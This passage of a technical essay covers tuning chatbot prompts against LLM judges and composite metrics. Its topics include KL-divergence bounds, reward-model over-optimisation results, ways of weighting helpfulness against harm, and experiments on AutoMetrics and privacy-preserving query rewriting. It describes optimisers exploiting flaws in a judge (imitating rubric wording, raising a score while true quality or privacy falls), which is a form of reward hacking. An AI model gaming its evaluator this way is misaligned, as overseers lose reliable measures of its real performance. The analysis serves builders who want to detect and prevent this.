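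$$d(\pi,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is zero if the two prompts produce every reply with the same probability, and it grows as the tuned prompt favours replies that were rare before. If the scoring error $\hat R - R$ always lies within an interval of width $M$, then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d(\pi,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

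The proof has two steps. Moving from one distribution to another changes the average scoring error by at most $M$ times the total variation distance between them. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, and it is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality.

For pass-or-fail scoring, the error on one reply is −1, 0 or 1, so $M$ is 2. The shop's gap grew by 0.12, which requires $d$ to be at least 0.0072. Keeping $d$ below that would have prevented the problem, but also almost any useful change, because KL divergence adds up over the words of a reply. An average of 0.01 per word over 100 words gives $d = 1$. The bound is then 1.41, which is uninformative because two pass rates can't differ by more than 1. The bound also covers only the disagreement between score and quality, so a prompt within it may still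 be worse than the original.

A method that stays closer to the starting prompt is not necessarily safer. Wahi gives a counterexample with three possible outputs, all with a true quality of zero. The judge wrongly gives the second a score of 1 and scores the others correctly. Two classes of policy each contain the starting policy and one alternative.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | Distance | Proxy gap |
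|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Alternative in class A | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Alternative in class B | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Class A reaches about 20 times as far as class B, but its largest gap (0.333, at the starting policy) is smaller than class B's (0.400). The alternative in class A moves probability away from the output that the judge overrates, while the one in class B moves probability towards it. This is consistent with the bound, which limits how much the gap can grow at a given distance but doesn't imply that it grows. True quality is zero throughout, so the example doesn't show quality falling.

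If one class of policies contains every policy in another, its maximum gap is at least as large. An optimiser that searches the larger class won't necessarily do more damage in practice, because it may never find the policy with the largest gap.

### Why limiting edits doesn't limit behaviour

Some optimisers limit how much of the prompt they may change at each step. This makes the changes easier to review, but the bound depends on how much the replies change, and a small edit can change every reply. Adding the line "Explain each answer using the terms of the quality guidelines" to the shop's prompt would change every reply, while adding a page of rules about returning damaged headphones would leave most replies unchanged.

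The limits are also weaker than they look, because one permitted edit may replace a large block of text and many small edits add up over a long run. Wahi recommends recording the prompt's total length and cumulative change, and measuring how replies shift on an independent set of questions. Computing $d$ exactly requires the model's output probabilities, which companies selling access to the model may not reveal. The shop could instead run both prompts on the same few hundred questions and compare features such as length, refusals and the use of phrases from the rubric. This would not give the bound's guarantee, but it would probably have exposed the imitation of the judge's wording.

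A second toy calculation suggests that restricting change helps when the score overrates rare, bad outputs, but not when it overrates a bad output that is already common. The calculation has five outputs and, as a rough stand-in for prompts, a family of policies that can shift probability in only one direction and by a limited amount. In the first case, true quality rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in the restricted family, whereas picking the best-scoring of ever more samples first raised it to 0.68 and then drove it down towards 0.10. In the second, the restricted family did badly too, ending with a score of 0.87 and a true quality of 0.04. A judge's error on common replies is therefore worth fixing before tuning starts, since even a tightly limited optimiser can exploit it.

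### Measurements of over-optimisation

The classic measurement of over-optimisation comes from training and selection, not from prompts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. They needed far more labels than people could supply, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They then optimised outputs against other, imperfect reward models, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of $n$ samples. The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

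For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d_s) = d_s(\alpha - \beta \log d_s), \qquad d_s = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the starting model}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak lies at $d_s = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. A builder can't use this to decide when to stop, because estimating the constants requires the gold scores, and the score under optimisation gives no sign of the peak.

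*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the results well when quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Adding a correction for length to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The effect of the amount of preference data on the curve is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law for its effect.

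Optimizing a flawed score can affect true quality in different ways. Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that choose among outputs, in which true quality could rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A large proxy gap can be harmless, as with the earlier judge that scored every reply one point too high. True quality can also stay flat while the score climbs. In Hu and Tang's follow-up runs on Banking77 with 16 selection cases, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, well within the noise.

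## Ways of combining several signals into one score

A builder who measures helpfulness and harmlessness separately still has to decide which prompt is better when the two measures disagree. Companies face the same problem when they run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) advise combining the metrics into an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure that the company believes drives its long-term goals. They warn that getting the combination right often takes several attempts.

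Suppose the electronics shop has three candidate prompts. Helpfulness is the share of questions that the replies fully answer. The harm-free rate is the share of replies without harmful content, such as unsafe battery advice or a false promise of a refund. Assume for now that these are the true rates.

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Harm-free rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 |
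| C | 0.90 | 0.80 |

### Putting the signals on one scale

Weights mean little unless the signals share a scale. If the shop's judge reported helpfulness from 0 to 100 while the harm-free rate ran from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, C's higher helpfulness would add 14 points to its lead over A, while the harm-free rate could never change the total by more than 0.3. The spread of scores matters even when the units match. Among candidates whose helpfulness differs by only one point, the harm-free rate almost entirely determines the ranking, even with a small weight.

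Percentage changes remove the units, but their size depends on what the builder counts. From A to B, the harm-free rate falls by 4%, while the number of harmful replies rises by 400%.

Another common method is to standardise each signal, using its mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the candidates:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma}$$

Standardising gives each signal the same spread, but it makes a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in the pool. With only A, B and C, standardised scores weighted 0.7 and 0.3 select C. Adding prompt D, which refuses nearly everything and has a helpfulness of 0.10 and a harm-free rate of 1.00, changes the winner to B. D comes last, but it nearly quadruples the spread of helpfulness, so each point of helpfulness counts for less.

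A builder can avoid this by calculating each signal's mean and standard deviation once, on a fixed set of reference prompts, or by choosing a "bad" and a "good" value for each signal in advance. The shop's two rates are both percentages of replies, so their raw values can be used here.

### Six rules applied to three prompts

In the table below, $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is the harm-free rate.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
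|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $0.7h + 0.3s$ | C (0.870; B has 0.845 and A 0.787) |
| Product | $h \times s$ | B (0.760; C has 0.720 and A 0.693) |
| Minimum | $\min(h, s)$ | B and C tie at 0.80 |
| Gate plus objective | Highest $h$ among prompts with $s \ge 0.98$ | A |
| Strict priority | Highest $s$, with $h$ to break ties | A |
| Pareto set | Every prompt that no other prompt beats on one measure while at least matching it on the other | A, B and C, from which a person chooses |

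A weighted sum trades one signal against another at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harm-free rate, a gain of one point in helpfulness offsets a loss of 2.3 points in harm-free rate, however many replies are already harmful. Over 10,000 replies, switching from B to C answers 1,000 more questions and produces 1,500 more harmful replies, yet the score rises. I doubt many shops would knowingly accept that trade. The winner depends on the weight given to helpfulness. A wins below 0.29, B between 0.29 and 0.60, and C above 0.60.

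When the score is the product of two measures, the gain in one needed to offset a loss in the other depends on their current levels, and a zero on either makes the score zero. If a reply's helpfulness is independent of its harmlessness, the product of the helpful rate and the harm-free rate equals the share of replies that are both helpful and harmless. A builder with both labels for each reply can count that share directly. The product still gives rare harms little weight, because a fall in the harm-free rate from 0.99 to 0.95 means five times as many harmful replies but lowers the score by only about 4%.

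The minimum depends only on the worst measure. A 0.80 counts as equally bad on either measure, so B, which leaves a fifth of questions unanswered, gets the same score as C, which gives harmful replies a fifth of the time.

With a gate, no amount of helpfulness makes up for missing the threshold, and all results above the threshold count as equally good. Tuning can therefore use up any safety margin above the threshold. For example, a prompt with a harm-free rate of 0.98 and a helpfulness of 0.71 would replace prompt A.

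Strict priority goes further, and would prefer a prompt with a harm-free rate of 0.991 and a helpfulness of 0.10 to A. Measured rates rarely tie exactly, so helpfulness would hardly ever affect the ranking. Treating small differences as ties fixes this but can create a cycle. Suppose differences below 5 points count as ties, and prompts P, Q and R have harm-free rates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91, with R the most helpful and P the least. Then Q beats P and R beats Q on helpfulness, but P beats R on harm-free rate.

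Using the Pareto set requires assuming only that more of each quality is better. However, somebody still has to choose a candidate from the set, and with many measures it may contain almost all of them.

### A compromise that no weights select

If B's harm-free rate were 0.88 instead of 0.95, B would still be in the Pareto set, since A is less helpful and C is more harmful. But B could no longer have the highest weighted sum, because it beats A only if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.52 and beats C only if that weight is below 0.44.

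B cannot win now because it falls below the straight line between A and C. The midpoint of that line has the same helpfulness as B, 0.80, and a higher harm-free rate, 0.895. For any weights, the midpoint's score is the average of A's and C's scores, so at least one of them scores as high as the midpoint. B scores no higher than the midpoint, and when all the weight is on helpfulness, C beats B. With its original harm-free rate of 0.95, B was above the line and could win.

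Rejecting B is sometimes reasonable, because a shop that sent half its customers to A and half to C would get the average of their rates, which is better than B's. But half the customers would face a much higher risk of harm, and a shop that wants a single prompt can't split customers this way. A weighted product, $h^{w}s^{1-w}$, doesn't select B either.

A gate with a threshold of 0.85 selects B, because A and B both pass and B is more helpful. At Google, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) used the same method in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* to trace a whole Pareto set. For experiments on a large recommendation system, they wanted a composite metric that was sensitive to small changes and correlated with long-term use. They divided the range of sensitivity into 14 bands, found the weights with the highest correlation in each band, and left the final choice to people. Similarly, a builder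 can group the prompts saved from a tuning run into bands by harm-free rate and keep the most helpful prompt in each.

### Qualities missing from the score

None of these rules protects a quality that nobody measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes that people value, where the optimiser's score depends on only some of them. All $L$ attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimiser can lower it and raise the score by spending the freed resource on a measured attribute. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

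Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the feed starts with 3 points each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. Moving resources towards the two measured attributes at first raises the total, to as much as 20 when all four have 5 points. Moving more lowers it, to 14.1 when revenue and engagement have about 7.1 points each and the other two have none.

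Under the general theorem, the outcome is worse than in the example, because total value eventually falls below any given level. The two main conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. The theorem also requires that lowering an attribute always frees some resource. In the example, lowering an attribute below zero uses more resources because its square increases, so the loss is limited.

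The argument applies only partly to prompts. When reply length is capped, facts and warnings compete for space, so a prompt tuned to include more product facts might make replies leave out a safety warning. But telling the model which jack the headphones use makes replies more accurate without making them less polite. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its limit, whereas a GEPA run may accept only about twenty candidates. A quality left out of the score can even improve if it has the same cause as a measured one.

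Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is to have the optimiser hold the omitted attributes constant, so that a gain in a suitable score is a real gain. Gates do this approximately, but only for attributes that are measured. The second is to keep revising the score so that it covers the attributes where a little more of the resource currently adds the most value. This guarantees improvement for a while if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. For the shop, this suggests short tuning runs, with staff reading a sample of replies after each one and adding a measure for anything that has got worse.

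### Overlapping signals and hidden groups

Adding a signal can unintentionally change the balance of a score. With equal weights on helpfulness and the harm-free rate, B wins. Suppose the shop adds a completeness grade, gives each of the three signals a third of the weight, and finds that completeness rises and falls exactly with helpfulness. Helpfulness now effectively has two thirds of the weight, and C wins. The shop can prevent this by checking how signals move together across prompts and merging near-duplicates before choosing weights.

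An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers write in Spanish, and the harm-free rate is 0.70 for them and 0.995 for everyone else. The overall rate is 0.980, which just passes the gate. Microsoft lists inclusivity and fairness among six properties of a good metric for A/B tests. The shop could set a separate gate for each group, but a random sample of 300 questions would include only about 15 in Spanish, so it would have to collect extra cases from small groups.

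### Cost, speed and signals that arrive late

Tuned prompts tend to be longer, which makes every reply more expensive, and a score without a cost term ignores this. Cost is easiest to include when the builder knows what a good reply is worth. If each fully answered question saves the shop $4 of staff time, an extra cent per reply pays for itself when helpfulness $h$ rises by at least 0.25 percentage points. With $c$ as the cost per reply in dollars, the objective becomes $h - c/4$. Dividing quality by cost works badly because a prompt that answers half the questions at one cent per reply scores higher than one that answers 90% at two cents.

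Each extra second of waiting rarely does the same harm. Customers may not notice a cut from one second to half a second, but many will leave after twenty seconds. A limit, such as 95% of replies within five seconds, reflects this better than the same penalty for every second.

Signals also arrive at different times. A judge's score takes minutes, while a report of harm can take up to a month. If half of all reports come in within a week, a new prompt's week-old replies will show half the report rate of the old prompt's month-old replies, even when both prompts are equally safe. The shop should compare replies of the same age.

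Most companies decide whether to keep a change before they know its slow outcomes. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities on how to make these decisions, and note that changes to a chatbot's system prompt may raise a similar problem. The experts largely agreed that a change's early and late effects are usually in the same direction, and that the early value of the long-term metric is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. Effects sometimes reverse, especially with changes to content quality. For example, when Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher after a year.

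Overall agreement between early and late results can also hide missed improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with measured effects at 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were worth launching based on the 63-day results. Agreement can be high despite these misses if most changes have no detectable effect, because the two methods will usually agree on those.

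### Where the weights come from

A weight in a composite score can express how much the builder values one quality compared with another, or how well a signal predicts an outcome. Data can estimate only the second kind. Problems arise when a builder treats predictive weights as value judgments.

Weights set by judgement are quick to choose and easy to explain. Han and colleagues, for example, fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in training runs at Meta while varying the weight on user reactions. People find decimals hard to judge, so it helps to ask about counts, such as how many unanswered questions the shop would accept to avoid one harmful reply. If the answer is three, the weights are 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for the harm-free rate, and A scores higher.

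Regression on human ratings finds the weights that best predict people's overall grades. Staff grade a few hundred replies, and the builder fits

$$\text{grade} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{helpful} + b_2 \times \text{harmless}$$

The coefficients reflect what raters noticed in those replies. If one reply in 100 is harmful, 200 rated replies will include about two harmful ones, far too few to estimate $b_2$. Overlapping signals also cause problems here. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares, a form of regression that stays stable when signals are highly correlated. But in its simplest version, each signal's weight depends on its own covariance with the ratings, so a duplicated signal still counts twice.

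Setting the weights by regression on a long-term outcome can give a signal the wrong sign if the regression uses ordinary usage data. The opening chapter of *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi and colleagues, gives an example from Microsoft. Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users see more errors and also stay longer. A regression of retention on crashes alone would therefore give crashes a positive weight.

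Past A/B tests are a better source. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) treats each test as a data point and fits a weighted combination of quick metrics to the long-term effects. This avoids the confounding between light and heavy users, but Sigerson and colleagues describe several remaining problems:

- The same chance differences between users affect both the quick metric and the slow one, so a simple regression finds a link even between tests of changes that did nothing. One remedy is to split each test's users at random, and take the quick metric from one half and the slow metric from the other.
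- The number of long tests must be at least the number of signals in the score, and many companies have too few.
- The weights may fail for a new kind of change. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could send a notification every seven days, which would raise the early number and break the link.

A prompt optimiser is likely to encounter the last problem, since it searches for whatever raises the score. This risk is also a reason to prefer simple formulas that people can inspect. The experts distrusted complicated indices when nobody could explain why they had changed. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) likewise found that linear models generally predicted future effects better than more flexible ones, whose estimates varied too much.

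Fitting a metric to past experiments can work well when a company has enough of them. Zito and colleagues fitted theirs to 300 experiments and tested it on more than 500 later ones. It detected 72% of the significant long-term effects on daily active users, compared with about 40% for the short-term value of the same measure, and never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. They refit the weights every five or six months.

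The best predictive weights also depend on the size of the test. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives weights for combining a quick proxy with the goal itself when the experimenter can observe both. For reasonably large experiments, they are approximately proportional to

$$\Big(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\Big)^{-1}\Gamma$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the true effects across experiments, $\Omega$ is the noise in individual users' results, $n$ is the number of users per arm, and $z$ is the cutoff for statistical significance. $\Gamma$ is the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true effect on the goal. As $n$ grows, the noise term disappears and all the weight moves to the goal.

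At Netflix, Chou applied this to 15 A/B tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the goal. Clicks got all the weight below about 2 million users per arm, 52% at 5 million, and about 10% at 25 million. In simulations, relying on the proxy alone led to more false approvals as the tests got larger, unless proxy and goal were perfectly aligned. Similarly, a bigger test set in prompt tuning doesn't remove a judge's bias.

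The shop cannot use any of these regressions to decide how many harmful replies to accept. A weight fitted to retention measures only how harm affects retention, and customers who get dangerous advice may never realise it is dangerous.

### One number or separate gates

The main argument for a single number is that it always lets an optimiser choose which of two prompts to keep. *Introduction and Motivation* recommends one metric, possibly a weighted combination, and gives the example of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Revenue alone would favour filling the page with advertisements, so Bing weighs it against measures of user experience, such as sessions per user. Agreeing on the formula in advance also prevents a team from picking whichever metric happened to improve.

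Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, make the case for gates at Spotify. They argue that a good combined metric takes long research and wide agreement, may not suit a varied business, and can leave experimenters unsure what their results mean. Spotify's rule recommends a change only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, improves significantly.
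2. For every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, the test rules out a fall larger than a set margin.
3. No metric gets significantly worse, including metrics such as the share of users with a crash.
4. The experiment passes checks on its own validity, such as whether the two groups are the right size.

Gates need a lot of data. Suppose a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails. Its chance of passing all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues restore the overall chance to 80% by giving each test more power, meaning a better chance of passing when nothing is wrong. With ten guardrails and one success metric, each test needs 98.2% power, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as 80% does. The guardrails need no correction for false approvals, because a bad change has to pass every one of them.

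A gate on a small sample can also pass prompts that should fail. A prompt with a true harm-free rate of 0.97 would score 0.98 or better in about a fifth of tests on 300 cases, and an optimiser that tries many prompts will find some that pass by chance.

I would combine the two approaches, using a weighted sum for things the builder is willing to trade against each other, such as helpfulness and cost, and gates for harms. Reporting every component separately takes almost no effort and lets people see which trade-offs the score reflects.

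### A specification for the shop

Before tuning starts, the shop could write down a rule that staff grade the replies in the final test without knowing which prompt produced them.

| Measure | Requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on ordinary questions | At most 12 harmful replies in 1,000 | Final test |
| Harm in small groups | At most 8 in 300 from customers writing in Spanish, and at most 8 in 300 from customers reporting a faulty battery | Final test |
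| Speed | 95% of replies within five seconds | Final test |
| Helpfulness less cost, $h - c/4$ | Significantly higher than for the starting prompt | Final test |
| Repeated questions and upheld reports | No significant rise over the starting prompt, for replies of the same age | Live trial |

1. **Search.** GEPA averages a score over cases, so it can't apply a gate to a rate directly. The judge instead gives each reply 0.25 for fully answering the question and 0.75 for containing nothing harmful. This scores A at 0.918, B at 0.913 and C at 0.825. The feedback set includes questions chosen to provoke harmful replies, because three ordinary questions would rarely reveal any.
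2. **Choice of finalist.** A and B are too close for the search score to separate reliably. The shop therefore saves every candidate, keeps the most helpful in each band of harm-free rate, and has the judge score those on 1,000 new questions. The finalist is the prompt with the highest $h - c/4$ among those that meet the 12-in-1,000 limit by the judge's count.
3. **Final test.** Staff grade the finalist and the starting prompt on another 1,000 questions, plus the finalist's 600 replies to the small groups. At a minute each, the 2,600 replies take about 43 hours. If A is the finalist and is 99% harm-free in every group, it has about a 79% chance of passing all the harm gates. B, at 95%, would produce about 50 harmful replies in 1,000 and almost certainly fail.
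4. **Live trial.** The shop gives the new prompt to a random half of its customers for a month, then waits another 30 days for late reports. Upheld reports are probably too rare for a statistical test to find a small rise, so staff also read every one as it arrives and can stop the trial early.

If the finalist fails a gate, the shop keeps the starting prompt. The shop shouldn't keep retesting the finalist on new questions until it passes, because a prompt with a true harm rate of 2% will still meet the 12-in-1,000 limit about once in 25 attempts.

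## Controlled experiments in tuning prompts against judges and composite scores

The shop's plan assumes that tuning a prompt against a judge will also improve the grades staff give its replies. An experiment can test this by giving the optimiser only a proxy score, such as the judge's, and measuring quality separately. Ryan and colleagues ran such an experiment with AutoMetrics, their tool for building a composite metric from human feedback.

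### Learning a metric from human ratings

AutoMetrics starts with a description of the task and a set of outputs that people have rated.

1. A language model writes new criteria for LLM judges. By default, the tool creates ten judges with a single criterion each, five with a longer rubric, one whose prompt includes rated examples, and one whose prompt MIPROv2 has tuned.
2. The tool adds a bank of 48 existing metrics and narrows the combined list to the 30 that look most relevant to the task.
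3. It scores the rated outputs on all 30, fits a regression that predicts the human ratings, keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, and fits the regression again.
4. It removes any newly written judge with a negative weight, then reports the remaining metrics with their weights.

The regression is partial least squares. Let $X$ be a table with one row per output and one column per metric, with each metric standardised, and let $y$ be the human ratings. The method looks for the weights

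$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \operatorname{cov}(Xw,\,y)^2$$

Among all sets of weights with the same overall size, these give the combined score the highest covariance with the ratings. Each weight is proportional to its metric's correlation with the ratings, so three metrics with correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 get weights of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. A last step converts the combined score $t = Xw^{*}$ into a predicted rating, $\hat{y} = \beta t$, with $\beta = t^{\top}y / t^{\top}t$.

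Ryan and colleagues remove negative weights from new criteria because each one describes something people should want, so a negative weight is probably an accident of the sample. Existing metrics may keep their negative weights, since readers can prefer shorter text. But if users really do dislike something that a judge rewards, such as thoroughness, the rule removes evidence of this that the builder would want before tuning starts.

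The next table compares the learned metric with a plain LLM judge given the human raters' instructions. The figures are Kendall's rank correlations, the share of pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.32 means that they agree on the order of 66% of pairs.

| Task | Learned metric, Qwen3-32B | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | Learned metric, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini |
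|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.272 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.259 |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.161 |
| Code acceptance | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Travel planning | 0.365 | 0.276 | −0.034 | 0.199 |

Ryan and colleagues' claim that AutoMetrics beats every alternative on all five tasks holds only with Qwen3-32B. With GPT-4o-mini, one existing metric did very slightly better on chatbot helpfulness (0.327), and the learned metric was useless on travel planning. The travel data set has only 72 plans, and the 95% interval over five runs was ±0.17, so some of the gap between the two models may be due to chance. On code acceptance, the learned metric clearly beat the plain judge.

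On the three tasks with enough data, the correlation stopped improving at about 80 rated examples. Smaller samples probably do worse because of chance. With 37 ratings, as in travel planning, an irrelevant metric's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the largest of 30 such correlations would typically be near 0.4 in absolute value. With 80 ratings, the largest would be about 0.26. Below 80 examples, the tool therefore defaults to using only the newly written judges, which tend to be less noisy. On code acceptance, the metric stayed weak even with hundreds more ratings.

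AutoMetrics also gave a lower score to deliberately worsened outputs in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. Spotting such outputs, like spotting the deliberately bad answers in Landesberg's experiment, is much easier than choosing between two decent replies. A metric built with one model also works less well when another model runs it.

### Tuning an airline agent with the learned metric

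For the tuning experiment, Ryan and colleagues used 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent with software tools helps simulated customers and the experimenter can check the outcome. They set aside 25 tasks for testing. They ran the agent eight times on each of the other 25, recorded the true result of every run, and fitted AutoMetrics to those 200 results. AutoMetrics recommended five judges, then removed two because their weights were negative. GEPA tuned the agent's prompt with the remaining three judges and, for comparison, with the true result.

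The untuned agent scored 0.60 on the test tasks. After 2,000 rollouts, the agent tuned with the learned metric scored 0.720 ± 0.06 over five trials, and the one tuned with the true result scored 0.680 ± 0.11. Tuning against a composite of judges therefore raised a measure of success that didn't come from those judges.

The evidence is thin, however. On 25 tasks, the three scores correspond to 15, 18 and 17 successes, so the learned metric leads the true result by only one task, well within the intervals. Its gain over the untuned agent was statistically significant across trials ($p < 0.05$), but the trials repeated the same 25 tasks. A success rate of 70% on 25 randomly chosen tasks has a margin of error of about 18 points. Some of that sampling error would affect all three agents equally, but the experiment still can't establish that a learned metric is as good as the true result.

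This result also doesn't show that a team can do without true results, because the metric was fitted to true results on the same tasks that GEPA then used for training. Human ratings would be noisier. Two hundred runs of 25 tasks are also less varied than runs of 200 different tasks, and Ryan and colleagues warn that a metric fitted to such data may pick up quirks of the sample. However, a learned metric may help GEPA in a way that a pass-or-fail result can't, since judges can give partial credit and explain their grades to the reflection model.

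### Quality and privacy in one score

PUPA, one of the benchmarks in the original GEPA experiments, combines two conflicting goals, privacy and answer quality. It consists of real chatbot queries that contain personal information. A small, trusted model rewrites each query without the private details, sends the new version to a stronger outside model, and uses the response to answer the user. A vague rewrite protects privacy but tends to produce a worse answer.

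GEPA raised the combined score from 80.82 to 91.85 with Qwen3 8B and from 78.57 to 94.47 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Agrawal and colleagues describe the score in their appendix as an aggregate of answer quality and leakage, with no formula, and their results tables give only the total. DSPy's *Tutorial* on the same task does give one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{q + (1 - \ell)}{2}$$

Here $q$ is 1 if a judge rates the answer at least as good as a large model's and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is the share of the user's identifiers that reached the outside model. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and $q$ is also 1 if its verdicts contradict each other.

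If the original experiment used this formula, its totals show that both parts ended high, but not that both improved. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the sum of quality and privacy (100 minus the leakage percentage) rose from 157.1 before tuning to 188.9 after. Since each has a maximum of 100, neither can have ended below 88.9. One could still have fallen from 100 to 88.9 while the other rose from 57.1 to 100, though more even gains seem more likely.

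Scores for single queries have the same problem. A query scores 0.5 if the answer was poor and nothing leaked, or if the answer was good and every identifier leaked. In the tutorial, one round of GEPA raised the test score from 76.5% to 86.1%. The log shows that 57 of 225 validation queries scored exactly 0.5 under the new prompt. The feedback text for GEPA's reflection model reports answer quality and leakage separately, but GEPA selects prompts by the combined score.

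Mitra and Mahmud used the same formula, with quality graded from 0 to 1, and set a pass mark of 0.7. The pass mark applies only to the combined score, so a perfect answer passes even if it leaks 60% of the identifiers. With GPT-4.1 Mini, their optimiser raised the pass rate from 44.7% to 71.1%, with ten queries newly passing and none newly failing. With GPT-4o-mini, seven newly passed and three newly failed. Each test had only 38 queries.

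*PAPILLON* (2024), which introduced the task, reports quality and leakage separately. Its tuned system kept answer quality on 85.5% of queries and leaked 7.5% of the private information. The equal-weight average of quality and information not leaked is 89, the same as for a system that kept quality on 78% of queries and leaked nothing.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, tuned the same system without including leakage in the score. They used SIMBA, another optimiser in DSPy, and scored the system on answer quality, the form of the rewritten query, and an estimate of how many people fit the description in that query. They measured leaked identifiers only afterwards, on queries from a separate set. The last column of the table applies the tutorial's equal weights to their averages.

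| Trusted model | Answer quality | Identifiers leaked | Average of quality and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 → 48 | 44 → 33 | 47 → 57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 → 67 | 29 → 11 | 63 → 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 → 83 | 25 → 36 | 75 → 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 27 → 46 | 55 → 62 | 36 → 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47 → 65 | 54 → 63 | 47 → 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83 → 80 | 35 → 67 | 74 → 57 |

Leakage rose in four of the six models. In the two smallest Qwen models, it rose while the average improved, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed the loss of privacy. In the largest Qwen model, leakage nearly doubled and quality fell too.

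The score's privacy term barely moved. Li and colleagues converted the estimated number of matching people, $k$, to a score of $\log_2 k / \log_2(400\text{ million})$. The logarithm keeps the difference between 1,000 and 100,000 people visible (0.35 against 0.58), where a plain fraction would round both to zero. But when a query contains too little information for an estimate, the estimator defaults to all 400 million, which scores 1. Five of the six models already scored above 93 out of 100 on this term before tuning, so quality drove most of the search. No comparison run included leakage in the score, and two models leaked less without any direct reward for it, so leaving leakage out may not fully explain the increases.

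*P2Skill* (2026), which compares ways of dividing work between local and cloud models, multiplies answer quality by the share of identifiers held back. An excellent answer that leaks every identifier therefore scores zero, whereas an equally weighted average would give it 0.5.

### Keeping the goals apart during the search

The builder can also wait until the end of tuning to choose a trade-off. *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tunes prompts for both task accuracy and safety. Its optimiser revises prompts for one goal until the gains stop, then does the same for the other. It keeps each prompt that scores best on one goal among prompts whose scores on the other are within a small distance $\delta$ of its own. Finally, it crosses the surviving prompts with one another, ranks the results by a weighted sum and offers the user the top five.

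This rule can keep a compromise that no weighted sum would select. If the shop's prompt B has the lower harm-free rate of 0.88 and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule keeps B because neither A nor C is close enough to compete with it. The final ranking would still place B last, at 0.840 against 0.845 for A and 0.850 for C, but the user would see it.

The second goal made a large difference on an orthography test, one of the three tasks on which Sinha and colleagues compared their method with others.

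| Search | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
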